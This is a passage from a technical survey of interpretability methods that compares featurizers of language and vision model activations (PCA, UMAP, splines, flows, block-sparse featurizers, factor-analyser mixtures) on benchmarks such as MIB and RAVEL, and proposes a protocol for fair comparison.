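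To steer text, Shafran and colleagues moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre μₖ, using h_new = (1 − α)h + αμₖ. They compared 250 centres with 250 sparse-autoencoder features in each setting, had a language model rate the text for fluency and for the intended concept, and kept the best of 15 steering strengths. The centres' median score was about twice as high as the features' in Gemma and a third higher in Llama, except at Llama's layer 8. However, the two methods steered towards different concepts, each with its own description. The experiment supports using regions as targets, but because each path to a centre was a straight line, it doesn't test whether a path should follow the curve between regions.

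The mixture can be fitted without labels, but finding which parts encode a particular variable requires them. For the benchmark, Shafran and colleagues trained a mask on task data to select the relevant centres and directions.

### Blocks of directions

A mixture of regions describes an activation mainly by its location. If an activation represents several unrelated concepts at once, it may be more natural to describe it as a sum. Sparse autoencoders do this with single directions, and a circle then ends up spread over several features that the analyst has to regroup. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, replace the single directions with small groups of directions, called blocks:

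1. A linear encoder turns the activation into a long list of coordinates, divided into equal blocks.
2. The featurizer keeps only the few blocks whose coordinates have the greatest overall length and sets the others to zero.
3. A linear decoder adds up the remaining blocks. Training reduces the difference between the result and the original activation.

This is the simplest of three versions. All three leave out the usual step that sets negative coordinates to zero, and Fel and colleagues found that leaving it out was important. A likely reason is that a circle around the origin needs positive and negative values on both axes.

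They first tested the method on artificial activations made by adding together points from several known shapes. The blocks recovered the shapes much better than a sparse autoencoder, even with the autoencoder's best directions chosen for each shape. The same block rule also improved mixtures of factor analysers. Knowing the true shapes makes this a useful check, but the data match the method's assumption that activations are sums of a few such shapes.

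The other experiments used vision models. In DINOv3, positions within one block corresponded to parts of an arch, from the base to the top. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, moving through a block for pretzels produced pretzels with different twists, and moving through other blocks changed the brim of a hat or the milk pattern on a cup of coffee. These edits show that the blocks affect the output, although Fel and colleagues present them as examples and don't give a success rate.

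Fel and colleagues also used a measure called stable rank to estimate how many dimensions a concept usually needs. Stable rank is usually defined as the total squared size of the data divided by the squared size along the largest direction, so it is 1 for a line through the origin and 2 for a circle centred on it. Across 32,000 blocks of 16 directions in DINOv3, it averaged between two and four and rarely went above four. They conclude that most concepts in vision models have several dimensions. But stable rank gives little weight to directions along which the data vary little. In the random walk from the PCA section, the first component holds 61% of the variance, so the stable rank is only 1.6 even though the curve bends through many dimensions.

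Training the blocks requires no labels, but the experimenter has to choose their size and how many to keep for each activation, and then work out what each block represents. Each block is flat, so it would capture the plane containing the weekday circle but not the circle itself. The experimenter would still have to fit a curve inside the block to steer around the circle.

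## How the featurizers are compared

PCA, UMAP, splines and flows make different assumptions and leave out different things, so a measure that suits one may be meaningless for another.

| | PCA | UMAP | Spline | Normalising flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape assumed | A flat subspace | A manifold whose scale can vary from place to place | A curve or surface, open or closed as the analyst chooses | Any shape that a continuous invertible map can straighten |
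| Labels needed | None | None | A value for each prompt and an arrangement of the values | None to fit a density, but a full hypothesis to train on interchange interventions |
| Exact decoder | Only with all components | No | Only for points on the curve | Yes |
| Remainder | Stays unchanged during an edit | Depends on the decoder, and can be zero for stored activations | Needs a separate rule | None |
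| Typical failure | Misses small but important directions, and straight paths cross empty regions | Loses distances and sometimes order | Fills gaps where no activations occur | Can make a wrong hypothesis look right |

### What each measure can miss

Reconstruction error is the average distance between an activation h and its reconstruction D(E(h)). Flows always score best on this measure, because even an untrained flow returns every activation exactly. Like explained variance, reconstruction error does not account for which directions the network uses. Swapping the entire activation involves no reconstruction error, but in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark it had the lowest average accuracy on seven of eight variables in Llama 3.1 8B.

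Interchange-intervention accuracy depends on what the network uses, but some variables are too easy to test a featurizer well. Near the end of the network, the last token's activation largely determines the answer, so replacing all of it produces the source's answer. For the letter of a multiple-choice answer, this full replacement reached 100% accuracy at its best layer. High accuracy can also come from a dormant path, or from a map flexible enough to succeed on a random network.

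A third measure checks that an edit leaves other attributes unchanged. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of changing a model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping French as its answer for the language Parisians speak. It averages a cause score, for changing the intended attribute, and an isolation score, for preserving the others. An edit that does nothing gets about 0% for cause and 100% for isolation, and replacing the whole activation does the reverse. Both average about 50%, so the average alone doesn't distinguish them. The isolation score also covers only the attributes tested, and it depends on the choice of cities, since replacing everything about Madrid with Mexico City would leave the language unchanged.

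Agreement of distances is a test of shape. Earlier sections described how two curves through the same items in the same order get high correlations almost automatically. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, avoid this by comparing several shapes on the same activations. For each shape, they write down the ideal distance dᵢⱼ between every two labels, such as the distance across a circle. They then fit a linear map W to three dimensions and measure the stress on activations left out of the fit:

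S = Σ (|Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ| − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A stress of 0 is a perfect match, but a low stress doesn't rule out other shapes. On the seven weekday centroids, a circle gets a stress of 0, but the hypothesis that the days are separate, equally distant clusters gets only 0.09. Tiblias and colleagues therefore repeat a tenfold cross-validation five times and prefer a shape only if it is significantly better than every alternative. The best-fitting shape can change with the question the model is asked. For birthdays, it was a circle when the model had to order the dates and clusters when it had to pick out a season.

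Low stress doesn't show that the network uses the shape either, because W can magnify a small pattern that later layers ignore. When Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the subspaces they had found, the model's reasoning got worse, while equal noise in random subspaces had a negligible effect. This is useful evidence that the subspaces matter, but a few random directions among thousands are unlikely to contain much that the task needs. A subspace with the same variance would be a stricter control.

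The naturalness of outputs along a path is a poor measure by itself, since a path that never moves scores well. Naturalness can also conflict with reaching the target. In the experiment on ages, the output-trained encoder of Oozeer and colleagues gave the target a far higher final probability than the baselines did, but its outputs along the way were the least natural.

The last measure is how close edited activations are to natural ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. It compares the natural cloud with both the edited cloud and itself, the latter to show how much distance to expect from sampling. An edit that replaces the whole activation does very well on this measure because its result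 is a real activation. An edit that sends Monday to Friday instead of the intended Thursday also does very well, provided the overall cloud keeps its shape.

### Opposite rankings

Two of these measures can rank the same pair of featurizers in opposite orders. This can happen in the weekday example, where the network reads the day from the angle and the fact from the sign of the third coordinate.

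The first featurizer uses UMAP to give each of the fourteen activations its own position, and decodes to the nearest stored activation. The second is a spline through the plane of the circle, smoothed so heavily that its radius is only 0.8. Editing with the spline moves the activation to the target day's point on it and leaves the third coordinate unchanged. Suppose the base and source always have different days, and their yes-or-no facts are independent.

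| Measure | UMAP with stored activations | Smoothed spline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0.22 |
| Day correct after the edit | 100% | 100% |
| Fact preserved | 50% | 100% |
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0 | 0.20 |

UMAP does better on reconstruction and closeness, while the spline does better on side effects. Accuracy on the day doesn't distinguish them. The spline is clearly better if the claim is that the coordinates encode only the day, even though none of its edited activations would occur naturally. Its smaller radius could matter if the network also used the distance from the centre.

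### RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*RAVEL* (2024) was an early attempt to score different kinds of featurizer on the same task. It uses facts about entities such as cities to test whether a method can change one attribute without changing the rest. It evaluated five families of interpretability methods as baselines on Llama 2 7B. DAS did best when its training combined several objectives.

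The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues includes the part of RAVEL on the continent, country and language of cities. It adds simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, school science questions from ARC, two-digit addition, and sentences where the model must choose between two names. MIB uses Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small, but doesn't test every model on every task.

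The table gives interchange-intervention accuracy for Llama, as a percentage. The main figure is the average over layers and types of source prompt, and the figure in brackets is for the best layer.

| Variable | DAS | Raw neurons | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions, answer position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Colour questions, answer letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
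| ARC, answer position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| ARC, answer letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Addition, carried 1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

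"Raw neurons" are the individual entries of the activation. For neurons, principal components and autoencoder features, the benchmark learns a mask that selects which coordinates to swap. Training the mask uses the hypothesised algorithm, so the results in the PCA column also involve supervision. DAS's lead is unsurprising because it is the only method that also trains the directions to maximise accuracy.

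PCA and sparse autoencoders usually did no better than raw neurons. For PCA, the amount of training data seems to explain part of this. Its average score for the answer position was 13 points below that of raw neurons in the colour questions, which have 110 training examples, but 3 points above in ARC, which has over 2,000. Mueller and colleagues also suspect that the small data set made the components worse.

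For the city attributes, the answer should change in half of the tests and stay the same in the rest. A method that always replaces everything, or never changes anything, should therefore score about 50%, and the full activation's averages of 47% to 53% are consistent with this. DAS's average for country is only slightly higher, at 58%. For the answer letter, almost every method scores close to 100% at its best layer, so only the averages distinguish the methods.

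No method found convincing evidence of a variable for the carried 1. Accuracy was at chance in Gemma, which splits numbers into single digits, and only a little better in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable or may represent it nonlinearly. The circular features that other researchers have found in Llama's addition fit both explanations.

GPT-2's score on the names task is a squared error, so lower is better. PCA came close to DAS for the position of the repeated name (2.24 against 2.20) but not for its identity (2.33 against 2.08).

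### Scores added since

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a competition on MIB. One team entered the featurizer track, with two extensions of DAS. The first passes the features through a tanh function, which maps them to values between −1 and 1. The second adds a small neural network.

On Llama, the simpler extension raised average accuracy from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country, and from 63% to 72% for language. It didn't help with the carried 1 (53% against 54%). The neural network version scored almost the same on the city attributes and slightly better than DAS on the answer position in Llama's colour questions (81% against 77%).

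These gains don't establish that the variables lie on curves. Arad and colleagues say the neural network is active only during training. If the final featurizer is linear, the improvement may come from better training. The small difference between the two extensions supports this explanation. Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible featurizer can learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls.

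Shafran and colleagues tested their mixtures of factor analysers on the city attributes and on the answer position in the colour questions. The table gives the best accuracy for each method.

| Model and variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Raw neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
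| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat raw neurons on five of the eight variables and sparse autoencoders on all eight. PCA was ahead of it for Llama's answer position, although Shafran and colleagues' summary implies that the mixture beat every unsupervised method everywhere. The mixture's leads over DAS for continent, 1.5 and 0.5 points, are too small to trust because Shafran and colleagues evaluated their own method on the benchmark's validation data and copied the other scores from Mueller and colleagues' paper. Its larger leads over sparse autoencoders, up to 15 points,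 are harder to dismiss.

Of the four families in the opening table, these benchmarks have published scores only for PCA. MIB accepts submitted code for new featurizers and their inverses, so someone could enter a flow. But a curve would have little chance to show an advantage on MIB's variables, because the carried 1 has two values, the answer position has four, and countries have no natural order. Every test also jumps directly from one value to another without checking the points in between. The four addition tasks from the steering experiments, which Oozeer and colleagues call a standard benchmark, do compare splines with straight lines. However, they measure paths of outputs and don't test whether the coordinates hold a variable of an algorithm.

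### Edits that leave the natural activations

Grant and colleagues ask what an intervention can establish if it produces an activation that the network would never produce on its own. In their simplest example, a class of activations fills a disc of radius r. Two of these activations are at (r, 0) and (0, r), measured from the centre. Combining the first coordinate of the first with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41r from the centre.

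They prove that if an experimenter swaps single coordinates between enough pairs of points, some result will fall outside the natural set unless that set is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens. For two points picked at random from a disc, it happens in about 9% of swaps. The result also depends on which coordinates are swapped. In the weekday example, swapping one coordinate of the circle usually gives a point off the circle, but swapping both of the circle's coordinates together always gives a natural activation, because any day can occur with either fact.

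Grant and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice with three methods: adding the difference between two class averages, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to use. In all three, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than sampling alone would explain. They stress that this doesn't make the conclusions drawn from these methods wrong.

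Some departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 has no effect, however large v is. If the network in the weekday example uses only the sign of the third coordinate, raising that coordinate from 0.1 to 0.3 does not affect the output. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim. An edit that leaves the final output unchanged might still change activations in the layers in between, which would matter for a claim about those layers.

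Other departures can mislead. Grant and colleagues construct a small network with four input values, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network chooses class A if the three outputs sum to more than zero. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate unit 1 and unit 2 respectively. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. None of these four activates unit 3.

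The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now outputs A. But units 1 and 2 are still off, and the whole score of 0.5 comes from unit 3. An experimenter who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the edit had switched on the network's normal mechanism for A. The same edit to the second B activation does work through unit 1, a normal route to A, so a single edit can work for different reasons on different inputs.

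Grant and colleagues then move the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations and find that the network no longer chooses A. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from leaving the natural set. The test is weaker evidence than it appears, because the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and the network gives it a score of exactly zero. The same projection would also cancel the edit that used unit 1. Splines could have a similar problem, since a spline passes through averages and the network may treat an average differently from every activation that went into it.

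A hidden change can also affect the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third possible answer, C, and a context value v. After the first edit, the network outputs A when v is below 0.75 and C when v is above that. On natural activations, it outputs C only when v exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only small values of v would see a successful edit and miss the side effect. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edits depart from natural activations and trying each edit in several contexts. In this network, checking which units become active would also reveal the problem.

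The counterfactual latent loss is an extra term in DAS training, meant to keep edited activations close to natural ones. For example, if an edited activation should represent a carry of 0 and keep the base input's other values, the method averages natural activations that have exactly those values. The loss penalises the edited activation's distance from this average and any difference in direction between the two. In a test of Boundless DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters, small weights on this term brought edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy.

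They also tried applying the loss only to the coordinates matched to variables, without the usual training on outputs. On artificial data with ten classes, the earth mover's distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with either kind of training. The new version also did better when they fitted the alignment to one group of classes and tested it on another.

The loss needs natural activations with the required combination of values, which may not exist if two variables always change together. It also pulls edits towards averages, and in Grant and colleagues' small network the average would be a point that the network doesn't classify as class A. Finally, it reduces harmless departures along with harmful ones. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to tell which departures are harmful, and that smaller departures don't guarantee the absence of hidden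 pathways.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

No published comparison puts all four families through the same tests. The ages task would suit one, because it has 91 ordered values. A fair version would report accuracy, side effects and closeness to natural activations together, and would follow these rules:

1. **Use the same layer, token position and prompts.** The shape of the activations can change with the question, as the birthday experiments of Tiblias and colleagues suggest. If each method may use its best layer, the experimenter should choose that layer on separate validation data.
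2. **Replace the same part of the activation.** The original steering study didn't do this. A simple solution is to fit every featurizer inside the same 64 principal components and keep the rest of the base activation. UMAP would need a trained decoder to take part.
3. **Match the number of coordinates and fitted parameters as closely as possible.** A periodic spline through seven centroids in 64 dimensions has 448 adjustable numbers. A two-dimensional DAS subspace of a 4,096-dimensional activation has 8,188, and a flow can have millions. Exact equality is impossible, so the experimenter should report accuracy at several sizes.
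4. **Leave out whole values as well as prompts.** New prompts about a familiar age test only whether the featurizer recognises that age. To test the shape, the experimenter could remove every fifth age, interpolate between its neighbours in each featurizer's coordinates, and decode the result. The decoded activation should be close to the missing centroid and make the model predict the missing age. A chain of straight segments through the remaining centroids should take the same test, to show whether a smooth curve adds anything.
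5. **Repeat the fit with the values in a shuffled order.** For a spline, swaps between known values will score the same, but predictions for the missing values should get much worse. If they don't, the order contributed nothing. For DAS and for flows that train on interchange interventions, the experimenter can shuffle the labels.
6. **Repeat the whole procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the model.** Because Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on such models with flexible maps, a high score on the trained model means little without this control. The comparison should use the same map size and training budget for both models, and test them on the same missing values.
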